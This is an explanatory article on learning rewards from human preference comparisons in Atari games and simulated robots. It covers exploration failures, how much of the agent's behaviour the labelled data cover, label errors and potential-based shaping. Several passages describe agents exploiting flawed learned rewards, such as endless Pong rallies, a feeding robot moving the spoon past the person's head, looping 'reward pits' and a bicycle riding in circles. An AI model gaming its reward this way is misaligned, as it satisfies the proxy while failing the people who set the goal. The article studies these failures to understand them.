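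Ibarz and colleagues then trained a DQN agent on synthetic labels, without human demonstrations. It scored 1,400 with 3,400 labels, equivalent to five full days of racing, and 1,600 with 6,800 labels. The expert game tester who recorded their demonstrations averaged 641, which is probably why demonstrations hurt performance in this game. For A3C with synthetic labels, Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 0 with both 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

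| Learner | True score | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C or A2C, standard form | 0 | 0 with 3,300 labels, 0 with 5,500 | about DQN's level with 5,500 labels (one run) |
| DQN | 348 to 476 for plain DQN, up to 2,077 for improved versions | 1,400 with 3,400 labels, 1,600 with 6,800 | not tested without demonstrations |

The middle column shows the effect of the learner, because both agents learned from the same kind of oracle. In the top row, the learner and the number of labels (5,500) stayed the same and only the labeller changed, so that row shows the effect of shaping. The left-hand column involves no reward model, so A3C's zero there means that learning from preferences did not cause the problem.

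The oracle's labels were good enough for DQN even though the reward model fitted them poorly. In Enduro, the model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, the largest gap in any of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the fine-grained scoring. A fast car earns points almost continuously, so two clips that look alike often differ by a point, and the oracle prefers one for a reason the model can't detect. The model still learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and its predictions correlated strongly with the score.

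### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The two learners were tested in separate studies that also differed in other ways. The teams chose clips by different rules, and Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, whereas Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. The controls probably differed too. Ibarz's agent could use all 18 joystick actions, half of which press the accelerator, while Christiano's team ran the games through OpenAI Gym, where Enduro has nine actions by default.

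The number of labels also differed, but that can't explain A2C's failure, since A2C had 5,500 labels and DQN did well with 3,400. The other differences could have affected the size of the gap, but they aren't needed to explain it, because DQN also outscores A2C when both train on the true score. The cleanest evidence comes from Keng and colleagues, who wrote all their learners in one code library so that differences in score would reflect the algorithms and not the programming. After 10 million steps, DQN scored 437 in Enduro and standard A2C scored 0.

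The human result is a single run, while the other curves in the same experiment are averages of three. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because standard A2C averaged 0.0 on Enduro over four runs in Keng and colleagues' benchmark and over three runs in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The single run is enough to show that A2C can learn Enduro from human labels, but not how reliably this works or how much depends on who does the labelling.

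Shaping is a plausible reason for the success, but Christiano and colleagues published no breakdown of the Enduro labels to confirm it. The instructions to labellers described good play as passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed, with no explicit request for shaping.

Even a labeller who followed these instructions exactly would have given a slow agent more information than the score does. Suppose the agent has no points, and three cars overtake it in one clip but only one does in the other. Both clips earn zero reward, so the oracle labels them a tie. A person told that getting passed is bad prefers the second clip, and from many such choices the reward model can learn that driving faster is better. Some of the shaping may therefore have come from the instructions, which penalise being overtaken even when the score does not.

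A direct test, which neither study tried, would be to program an oracle to prefer the faster car, or the one closing in on the car ahead, and see whether A2C then learns.

### Whether exploration is really the cause

The best evidence that exploration is the problem comes from Bellemare and colleagues, who gave A3C a bonus for novel screens on top of the true score. Its average score in Enduro rose from 0 to 749 with sticky actions, and it reached 695 without them. Standard A3C can therefore learn the game once something pushes it into new situations. The bonus may also have worked as a kind of shaping, since driving further along the road reveals more new scenery.

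Other results suggest that exploration is only part of the problem. Keng and colleagues also tested A2C with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a different way of estimating how much better an action turned out than expected, and it scored 787. PPO, another policy-gradient method, scored 1,926, more than any version of DQN in the benchmark. The failure is therefore specific to certain policy-gradient learners, including the one Christiano and colleagues used.

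Christiano and colleagues' A2C updated its policy every five steps, or three times a second. When the agent passed a car, the point could directly reinforce only the actions since the last update, although the acceleration that made the pass possible may have begun much earlier. For earlier actions, the learner had to rely on its own estimate of how promising each situation was, which is useless at the start of training. GAE blends estimates over many different numbers of steps, so a reward can directly affect actions further back.

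At the start of training, both versions of A2C explore by sampling actions from a nearly uniform policy. If the GAE version learned to drive, its early random play must have included some passes. The standard version presumably also passed some cars but didn't learn from it, unless some other setting made the difference. This fits a remark by Christiano and colleagues that ties between clips with no reward never made up a large majority of their data, which would be surprising in Enduro if the agent almost never gained or lost a point.

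The most likely explanation is that passes are rare under random driving and standard A2C also learns too little from each one. A novelty bonus or human shaping would help with either problem, because both reward the agent for building up speed well before it passes another car.

### What DQN might be doing differently

None of these studies isolates the feature of DQN that makes it succeed in Enduro, so the few obvious explanations are conjecture.

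One is the replay memory, which lets DQN learn from the same lucky pass many times. But a replay memory is evidently not enough on its own. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also reports results for ACER, a relative of A3C with a replay memory (50,000 steps in the settings listed in *P3O* (2019)). After 10 million steps in Enduro, ACER scored 0.0, the same as A2C, while PPO scored 758. A larger memory might do better. Keng and colleagues' DQN could store 200,000 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues' agent could store a million.

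With a learned reward, the replay memory could also help because Ibarz and colleagues' agent rescored old experience with the current reward model. The agent could still learn from a pass made before the model had learned that passing is good, whereas A2C would already have discarded that experience. This may have helped DQN with synthetic labels, but it can't explain why DQN also learns from the true score.

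Persistence is a more likely explanation, as in Freeway. If an untrained DQN happens to assign the accelerator the highest value, the car keeps accelerating and soon earns points, as it did when Schleede and colleagues held the button down. An untrained A2C agent releases the accelerator after a tenth of a second on average.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, A2C and ACER both scored zero in Freeway, as they did in Enduro. PPO scored 32.5 in Freeway, even though it samples its actions from a policy just as A2C does. Persistence at the start may be one way to learn these games, but it isn't the only one.

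DQN also needs enough training. Schleede and colleagues' DQN averaged 0.34 points over 100 games, less than the 1.50 it had averaged in a 10-game run with more random actions. They had more success with a much simpler network that was initially biased towards accelerating and reached a high score of 65. Their project was small and the learners weren't carefully matched, but the result suggests that a slight initial bias towards driving forward can get an agent past the stage where it gets no reward.

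### Staying level with other cars

Christiano and colleagues also used Enduro for a task that the game doesn't score, which was to keep level with the other cars. The agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons that the researchers labelled themselves. After only 4 million frames, it stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each game. It still had trouble when the background changed, which happens in Enduro as the weather and time of day change.

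The agent used the same settings as in the main Atari experiments, so this is a second case of A2C learning to control its speed from human feedback. The task is easier to explore than the race, though, because a labeller can see whether the agent is keeping pace with another car whenever one is on the screen. Even clips of poor driving can therefore differ in quality, so the agent can get useful feedback before it completes an overtaking manoeuvre.

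In a later independent reproduction, A2C learned the same behaviour in about two and a half hours, on a version of the game shortened so that the weather never changed. Labelling 500 pairs of clips from a random policy took the first hour. The reproduction omitted several features of the original method, including the multiple reward models, and used randomly chosen clips.

By the end, the labelled clips covered almost every position the car could have on the track. This makes the task a weak test of whether the reward model can generalise, because a model that had only memorised which positions were good might have done just as well.

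## Behaviour that is never reached is never labelled

In Enduro, A2C probably passed a few cars by chance but failed to learn from doing so. In Montezuma's Revenge such successes are much rarer, and learning from comparisons makes each one less useful. An agent trained on the game's score is rewarded as soon as it picks up a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward may get nothing for its first key, because the reward model has never trained on a clip of an agent picking one up.

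Poor exploration and a poor reward model reinforce each other. If the agent stays in the same few situations, the labeller sees only those situations, and the reward model learns nothing about the rest of the game. Training then does not steer the policy towards the parts it hasn't visited. Ibarz and colleagues list this as one of two main problems with learning from preferences alone. The other is that comparisons convey little information per hour of human work.

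### From a lucky success to a learned reward

The reward model can learn from a success only if it appears in a labelled clip, which is unlikely. Ibarz and colleagues trained in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with a labelling rate that fell to about a tenth of its starting value. On that schedule, the software drew roughly 105 clips from the first round and 10 from the last. A reward earned in the first round had about a 1 in 38 chance of appearing in a clip, compared with about 1 in 420 in the last round. A third of all the labels came from the first tenth of training, when the agent was least likely to have achieved anything.

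Even a labelled success might not train the reward model, because the software set aside 37% of the comparisons to check for overfitting.

Even if the label raises the predicted reward for picking up a key, the agent still needs an experience of doing so to learn from. As in Enduro, DQN can learn from an old success in its replay memory, whereas A2C has to find the key again. But the label must arrive before that success leaves the memory. The oracle labelled clips after every round, which is soon enough. Human labellers worked in batches about every 12 rounds, or 1.2 million steps, so the oldest experience in a batch had left the memory by the time it was labelled.

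### How many comparisons are informative

Suppose a share p of clips contains a reward, and all rewards are the same size. A comparison is informative if exactly one of the two clips contains a reward. If the software picks clips at random, the chance of this is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The table shows what this means for the full schedule of 6,800 labels, assuming that p stays the same throughout training.

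| Share of clips with a reward (p) | Average time between rewards | Informative pairs in the first 500 | Informative pairs in all 6,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 hours | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 28 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| 1% | 2.8 minutes | 10 | 135 |
| 10% | 17 seconds | 90 | 1,224 |
| 50% | 3 seconds | 250 | 3,400 |

At p = 0.1%, the agent earns about 2,000 rewards in a run of 50 million steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive all of them, but the reward model gets about 14 informative comparisons. There is a 37% chance that the first 500 labels include none.

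Montezuma's Revenge is probably much worse than that. DQN trained on the true score averaged 0.02 points per game in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments. The first key is worth 100 points, so this average equals one key in 5,000 games. Since a game lasts much longer than a clip, p must be well below 1 in 5,000. Even at 1 in 5,000, the full schedule would contain fewer than three informative pairs.

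Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person's preferences provide a few hundred bits of information an hour. At p = 0.1% and 750 labels an hour, they provide about 17 bits an hour, because nearly every label is "tie".

Longer clips would help, since a clip of 250 steps is about ten times as likely to contain a rare reward as one of 25. But they take longer to watch, and it is harder to tell which step led to the preference. In simulated robotics, Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

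### What a reward model learns from ties

Ties can still be useful. If one clip shows the character on a ladder and the other shows it on the floor, a tie is evidence that being on a ladder earns nothing in itself. Christiano and colleagues considered ties a significant source of information as long as they were not too common. But a reward model that gives every clip the same score fits any number of ties perfectly.

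This also makes it hard to tell whether the reward model has learned anything. Since the loss on a tie can't fall below log 2, the lowest possible average loss depends on the share of ties. At p = 0.1%, a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.692, compared with 0.693 for a model that rates everything equally. Ibarz and colleagues report many ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and in both games the loss stayed fairly close to its lower bound. With so many ties, a loss near the bound is weak evidence that the model can recognise a reward.

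A reward model that has learned almost nothing can still influence the agent. If its predictions differ only slightly and by accident, rescaling them to a fixed spread magnifies those differences, and the agent may start to pursue them. An agent trained on the true score receives only zeros until it finds a reward, so it has no accidental differences to pursue.

### Comparisons that teach survival

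The arithmetic so far leaves out the penalty the oracle applied when a game ended. A clip that contains the end of a game loses to one that doesn't, so comparing the two is informative even if the agent never scores. If 5% of clips contained a game ending, about 650 of the 6,800 comparisons would be informative for this reason alone.

These comparisons train the agent to stay alive, which is useful only if it also has an incentive to move. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can avoid the penalty by standing somewhere safe. To reach the first key, it has to pass a creature that can kill it, so a reward model that penalises death but hasn't learned to reward keys discourages attempts that might lead to one. Ibarz and colleagues got a passive policy in a run where a human labeller punished deaths, even though the agent started with demonstrations.

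The number of informative comparisons is therefore a poor measure of label coverage. A data set can contain hundreds of them even if none shows the behaviour that earns points.

### Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues trained DQN agents from synthetic preferences alone, using 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 labels, and ran each condition three times. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents made no progress at any of these label counts. In Hero, more labels did not improve performance.

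With demonstrations, extra labels did improve results in all three games. The oracle and reward model were the same as in the runs without demonstrations, so extra labels could evidently help once the agent played well enough to produce varied clips. This supports the explanation that the labels in the other runs covered too narrow a range of behaviour, although demonstrations also train the policy directly, so the clips were not the only difference.

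The results for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye don't show how much difficulty the preferences added, because plain DQN also fails in these games with the true score. Hero is more informative, because DQN averaged over 12,000 points there with the true score, so it can find plenty of rewards by itself. One explanation for the lack of improvement is that an agent stuck in the early part of the game keeps producing similar clips, and 6,800 labels on those clips cover little more than 1,133 do.

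The result on Hero could have other explanations. The reward model's loss there was 50% to 100% above the lower bound, so it didn't fit the labels especially well. Comparisons also show only which reward is larger, not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, the oracle gives the same label for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. The model can learn that 100 is much better than 11 only if it also sees comparisons that link the two. Ibarz and colleagues did not measure how varied the clips were, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

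### Why wrong labels do most harm when rewards are rare

Human labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by adding errors to the oracle's labels, using agents that had demonstrations. Errors at these rates made little difference in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

The likely reason is that there are few correct preferences to outweigh the false ones. At p = 1%, about 135 of the 6,800 labels are informative. If errors are equally likely on every label, an error rate of 5% to 10% makes 340 to 680 labels wrong, nearly all of which should have been ties. The reward model then trains on several times as many false preferences as true ones.

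This calculation depends on errors also falling on ties, and Ibarz and colleagues do not say how their experiment treated ties. If errors only reversed real preferences, they would affect 7 to 14 of the 135 informative labels, and correct labels would still far outnumber wrong ones. Human labellers can make both kinds of mistake, since a slip of the finger can turn a tie into a preference.

False preferences between two worthless clips are random, so over many labels they should partly cancel out. But when a situation appears in only a few clips, there may be no other labels to offset a wrong one. The model may then predict a small reward for something irrelevant, such as standing in a particular corner.

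Even a very small false reward can compete with a distant real one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for a key 70 steps away is worth 0.49 to the agent at the start. A false reward of 0.005 per step, collected indefinitely by staying in the corner, is worth

$$\frac{0.005}{1-0.99} = 0.5$$

The agent would do slightly better by staying in the corner, even if it already knew how to get the key. In a game where points come every few seconds, an error of this size would hardly matter. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the predicted reward rise at times while the true score fell, especially with noisy labels. One would expect this if the agents were pursuing false rewards. New labels could correct such errors because the agent's current behaviour kept appearing in the clips.

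### Exploring while the reward changes

A learned reward changes throughout training, so an action that looked useless early on may become the best one later. By then, the policy may rarely choose it. If its probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the agent must encounter the same situation about 10,000 times before it tries the action under the new reward.

Christiano and colleagues took account of this in their robotics experiments. They used trust region policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in a single update and so normally keeps it from settling on one behaviour too soon. They were concerned that this would not ensure enough exploration when the reward was changing, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, the only setting of the reinforcement learner that they changed. They set it to 0.01 in all the robotics tasks except one, where they used 0.001.

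The Atari agents used A2C's standard entropy bonus, so they learned from a changing reward without any extra incentive to explore. A larger bonus might have helped in Enduro, but probably not much in Montezuma's Revenge, where even uniformly random play hardly ever reaches the key.

### Pong with all the labels at the start

Pong is easy to explore, but labels can fail to cover the agent's behaviour there too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, they got agents that fell into endless rallies. Those agents had 5,000 synthetic labels, almost as many as the usual 5,500, so a shortage of labels can't explain the failure.

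An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so clips of its play show hardly any points being won. From these clips, the reward model can learn that missing the ball is bad but has little chance to learn that beating the opponent is good. An agent trained on that reward can then earn a high reward by keeping the rally going indefinitely.

Labelling during training solves this problem. Once the agent can keep a rally going, it sometimes wins a point, and a labeller who sees that can reward it. This fails in Montezuma's Revenge because new labels only help if the agent does something new. Ibarz and colleagues labelled clips throughout training, but their agents without demonstrations still made no progress in the game.

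### When low error on the data leads to a bad policy

As the Pong result illustrates, a reward model can be accurate on the labelled data and still produce a bad policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this in a simple setting. The agent makes a single choice, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner must estimate the weights from n comparisons collected in advance.

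Let Δᵢ be the true difference in reward between the two actions in pair i, and let Δ̂ᵢ be the estimated difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error on the data satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\big)^2 \;\le\; K\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where K depends on the size of the features and weights but not on n. The error therefore goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. Yet Zhu and colleagues also prove that there is a case with just four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any n greater than 1. The two results are compatible because the error counts only pairs in the data, and an action that rarely appears there contributes almost nothing to it.

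As a smaller example, suppose an agent can stand still, worth 0, or walk into a trap, worth −1. Thousands of comparisons between the two have made their estimated rewards accurate. The agent has also tried a third behaviour, which appears in only one comparison, against standing still.

If the third behaviour is also worth −1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the label wrongly favours it. When that happens, the model ranks it above standing still and the agent chooses it every time, so the average loss is 0.27. More comparisons between standing still and the trap would not reduce that loss, although they would bring the average error on the data closer to zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the same risk in an experiment with three actions, where one accounts for 93% of the data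 and the others for 4% and 3%.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which scores each action by a cautious estimate that is lower when there is less data about that action. In their four-action case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the smaller example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would stand still and avoid the loss.

But suppose the third behaviour is picking up a key, worth +1. The ordinary agent misses the key when its single label is wrong, which happens 27% of the time, whereas the pessimistic agent always misses it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which pessimism keeps an agent close to its existing data and optimism encourages it to explore beyond them. Pessimism therefore protects well against false rewards in poorly covered situations, but it worsens exploration difficulty.

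Experiments with neural networks give similar results. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot arms, using 52,326 synthetic preferences for each. They collected the data in advance by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy's actions. The models predicted new preferences of the same kind very accurately, but policies trained with these models performed badly.

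| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward rated the bad policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward model rather than the reinforcement learner. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in one direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

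Poor coverage is only part of the explanation. Removing irrelevant features, such as the arm's joint angles, from the reward model's input greatly improved results on the reaching task. Tien and colleagues also found that label errors made this kind of failure worse.

### What the labelled data have to cover

The data do not need to cover every possible behaviour. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can be enough to cover one good policy. They consider a fixed set of comparisons between whole trajectories, which are complete records of what the agent saw and did. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

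- The chance that a person prefers one trajectory rises with the difference in true reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- The true reward function is one of the candidates that the learner considers.
- Rewards lie within known limits.
- The learner knows how the environment responds to every action.

The last assumption removes exploration difficulty for the policy, since an agent with a perfect model of the game can plan a route to the key without having followed it before. Any remaining difficulty comes from the labels.

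The algorithm finds all the candidate reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them, which is another form of pessimism. The theorem compares this policy with a target policy, which can be any policy one would like to match. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}$$

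J is the expected true reward, n is the number of comparisons, and c is a constant. 𝒩 measures the variety of candidate reward functions, and κ is large if preferences are so one-sided that they don't show how much better one trajectory is than the other.

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate reward functions, of a candidate's error about the target policy to its typical error on the labelled pairs. Both are errors in predicting differences in reward, and for the target policy the difference is between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. If some candidate fits every labelled pair perfectly but is wrong about the target policy in the relevant direction, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

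In the worst case, where the candidates include every possible reward function, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{\text{probability of trajectory } \tau \text{ under the target policy}}{\text{probability of } \tau \text{ in the data}}$$

In the earlier game, only one exact sequence of ten actions earns the reward. The target policy plays the sequence every time, but random play does so once in 3.6 trillion attempts, so C_tr is 3.6 trillion. If half of the recorded trajectories were demonstrations of the sequence, C_tr would be about 2.

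A reward model that generalises well can work with much less coverage than this. Without such generalisation, the requirement is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some cases every learning method needs more comparisons as C_tr grows.

They also prove that covering each correct step separately is not always enough. Suppose the data contain the right action half the time at each of 25 steps. The ratio is 2 at each step but 2²⁵, or about 34 million, for the whole sequence. When the labels compare whole trajectories, the loss can stay large however many labels the learner has, even if every step is well covered. Learning from ordinary rewards is easier in this respect, since the agent receives a separate number for every step.

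These theorems do not predict what will happen in a particular Atari game. The preference experiments used neural networks, short clips and labels collected during training, and the agents did not know the rules of the games in advance. Zhan and colleagues extend their result to unknown environments, but the data must then also cover the environment's behaviour along the target policy's route. Their exact algorithm generally requires too much computation to be practical, although they suggest an approximation.

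More recent work also treats coverage as the main obstacle. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward in terms of the error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. The error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large if the policy often visits regions with few labels.

Collecting labels in rounds from the current policy can improve coverage as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a well-designed first batch of data guarantees good coverage in all later rounds. In the Atari experiments without demonstrations, the first batch came from an untrained policy, which in Montezuma's Revenge almost never reaches even the first key.

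## When human judgements guide exploration and when they trap the agent

In Montezuma's Revenge, a human labeller could guide the agent to the reward by preferring clips in which the agent moves towards the key, long before it picks it up. Such shaping has worked in a few tasks, but in Montezuma's Revenge human labels did worse than the oracle's.

### Human labels compared with the oracle's

Ibarz and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using agents that also had demonstrations. Leaving out Enduro, they found:

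| Game | Human labels compared with synthetic ones | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | better | labellers shaped the reward |
| Hero, Private Eye, Q*bert, Seaquest | similar | in Hero and Q*bert, people missed small differences in reward, but these mattered little over longer stretches of play |
| Breakout, Pong | clearly worse | labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring |
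| Montezuma's Revenge | clearly worse | labellers punished deaths and made mistakes |

Christiano and colleagues trained agents without demonstrations and found that, in most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. They suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at uneven rates, which drew too many labels from a narrow part of the agent's play.

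Both teams had only single runs with human labels to go on, so small differences mean little.

### Where shaping helped

The clearest success is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run to the right. It did significantly better with 700 human labels than with 700 synthetic ones, whereas in the other robotics tasks human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient. Christiano and colleagues attribute Ant's result to their instructions, which told contractors to look first for a robot that was "standing upright". If neither robot was upright, contractors were to choose the one with the higher body, using speed only to break ties. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the human labels.

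The researchers, not the labellers, thought of this shaping. It also rewards something the robot should do all the time, so an agent that keeps collecting the reward is still doing what the researchers want.

Ibarz and colleagues say implicit shaping probably caused the Beam Rider result, but they don't break down the labels. The game is easy to explore, so the result is weak evidence that people can guide an agent to rare behaviour. Enduro is better evidence because A2C scored nothing in that game without human labels.

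### Where it backfired

Human labels can trap an agent in games that are hard to explore, where one might expect them to help most. Ibarz and colleagues analysed the labels and found that the labeller preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what they call reward pits, in which the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour.

The passive policy in Montezuma's Revenge came from punishing deaths, which the game's score does not do. Suppose picking up the key is worth K, dying costs D, and nine attempts in ten end in death. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is then worth

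$$0.1K - 0.9D$$

This is negative if D is more than a ninth of K, and the agent then does better by standing still. A penalty for dying doesn't always have this effect. The oracle penalised the end of a game, and agents with demonstrations still reached about 3,000 points using its labels. The result depends on the size of the penalty and on how often attempts fail.

Labelling errors are a third possible cause of the poor result, and this game is especially sensitive to them. One human run is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed. An oracle that preferred movement towards the key, made no errors and did not penalise dying would isolate the effect of reward pits.

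In Pong and Breakout, the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Breakout, the labellers' instructions may be partly responsible. Hitting the ball is the first item in Christiano and colleagues' guide for the game, and Ibarz and colleagues gave their labellers similar instructions. But under the guide for Pong, labellers were meant to favour balls that get past the opponent. They probably favoured mere hits because a 1.7-second clip is more likely to show a hit than a point.

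### Why rewarding progress can create a trap

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a key at one end. Labellers prefer clips in which it moves towards the key, and the reward model learns to give +1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step back. The model can detect the direction of movement because its input is four consecutive screen images. Nobody has labelled anything beyond the key yet, so assume the predicted reward there is zero.

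An agent that paces to and fro earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.3$$

Now suppose the agent is one step from the key, and the key itself adds a reward of K. Taking the key is worth 1 + K. Stepping back and then pacing is worth 0.99 × 50.3, or 49.7. The agent therefore turns back unless the key is worth about 49 times as much as a step towards it.

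The reward model is unlikely to learn such a large number from comparisons. If a person prefers the clip with the key 99 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a reward difference of only log 99, or 4.6. The allowance for random answers caps predictions at 95%, so larger differences hardly change the loss.

New labels can correct this only if the labeller can see what is wrong. An agent that walks 25 steps towards the key and 25 steps back earns about 56, even more than one that turns round at every step. A 25-step clip can never show the whole 50-step loop, so the labeller sees the agent either approaching the key or moving away from it, and continues to prefer the approach.

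The same thing happens with rewards that people write by hand. In the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

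### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

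Their theorem states that adding F to the original reward never changes which policies are optimal.

In the corridor, let Φ be the number of steps by which the agent is closer to the key than at the start. The first step towards the key earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and the step back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. Since the step back comes one step later, its discounted value is −0.99, which cancels the gain. The agent now earns no total reward from pacing back and forth.

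The proof starts from the equation that defines the value of an action under the best possible play:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the same equation for the task with the extra reward, where the value of an action is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given situation loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that the potential there is zero.

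Unless one knows more about the task, only potential-based shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Any other shaping reward changes the optimal policy in at least one task.

Potential-based shaping can help a learner without changing its goal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a value-based learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Shaping therefore gives the learner a better first guess about where to go, which later experience can correct.

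Other kinds of shaping can also work, even without the theorem's guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards that lack it. The preference for an upright Ant is another example.

Labellers could also avoid the trap in the corridor without knowing the theorem. Suppose they prefer a step forward to standing still 73% of the time, and standing still to a step back equally often. The reward model then learns +1, 0 and −1, and pacing is worth only

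$$1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \dots = \frac{1}{1+\gamma} \approx 0.5$$

So the important question is whether people object to a step back as strongly as they approve of a step forward.

### How people reward and punish

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had participants train a virtual dog to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants watched the dog take one step at a time and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats). The researchers looked for positive reward cycles, loops that bring the learner back to its starting point with more reward than punishment.

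In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 separate steps by different dogs. Judgements from 36 people gave a positive total reward to a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden, and the average total was +1.20. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value repeating this loop forever at about 20, while the largest reward anyone could give for entering the house was 1.

Of the 39 participants, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 used what Ho and colleagues call state training, rewarding the dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house. A reward-maximising dog could then collect praise by walking back and forth on the path. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising learner.

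People didn't seem to assume that the dog was short-sighted. 92% said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that gradually improved. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 people still gave it a net positive reward, with an average of +0.67. Some had begun to praise the dog less as it learned, which reduced the net reward for looping but usually did not eliminate it.

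In a longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues added experiments in which people trained real learning algorithms. They again found that people strongly tended to use reward as a message meaning "that was the right thing to do". Unlike a learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible, one that understands praise this way can learn the task even if the feedback contains positive cycles.

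These experiments used small grid worlds, and participants scored single steps rather than comparing clips. The results still make reward pits less surprising, because Ibarz and colleagues' agents maximised a sum of rewards learned from judgements that people may have meant as comments on the agent's behaviour.

### Feedback that depends on how well the agent already plays

People also judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with another virtual dog. They told participants that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain cells, and for two rounds it behaved that way. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

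On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that third round an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They therefore praised the same step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise.

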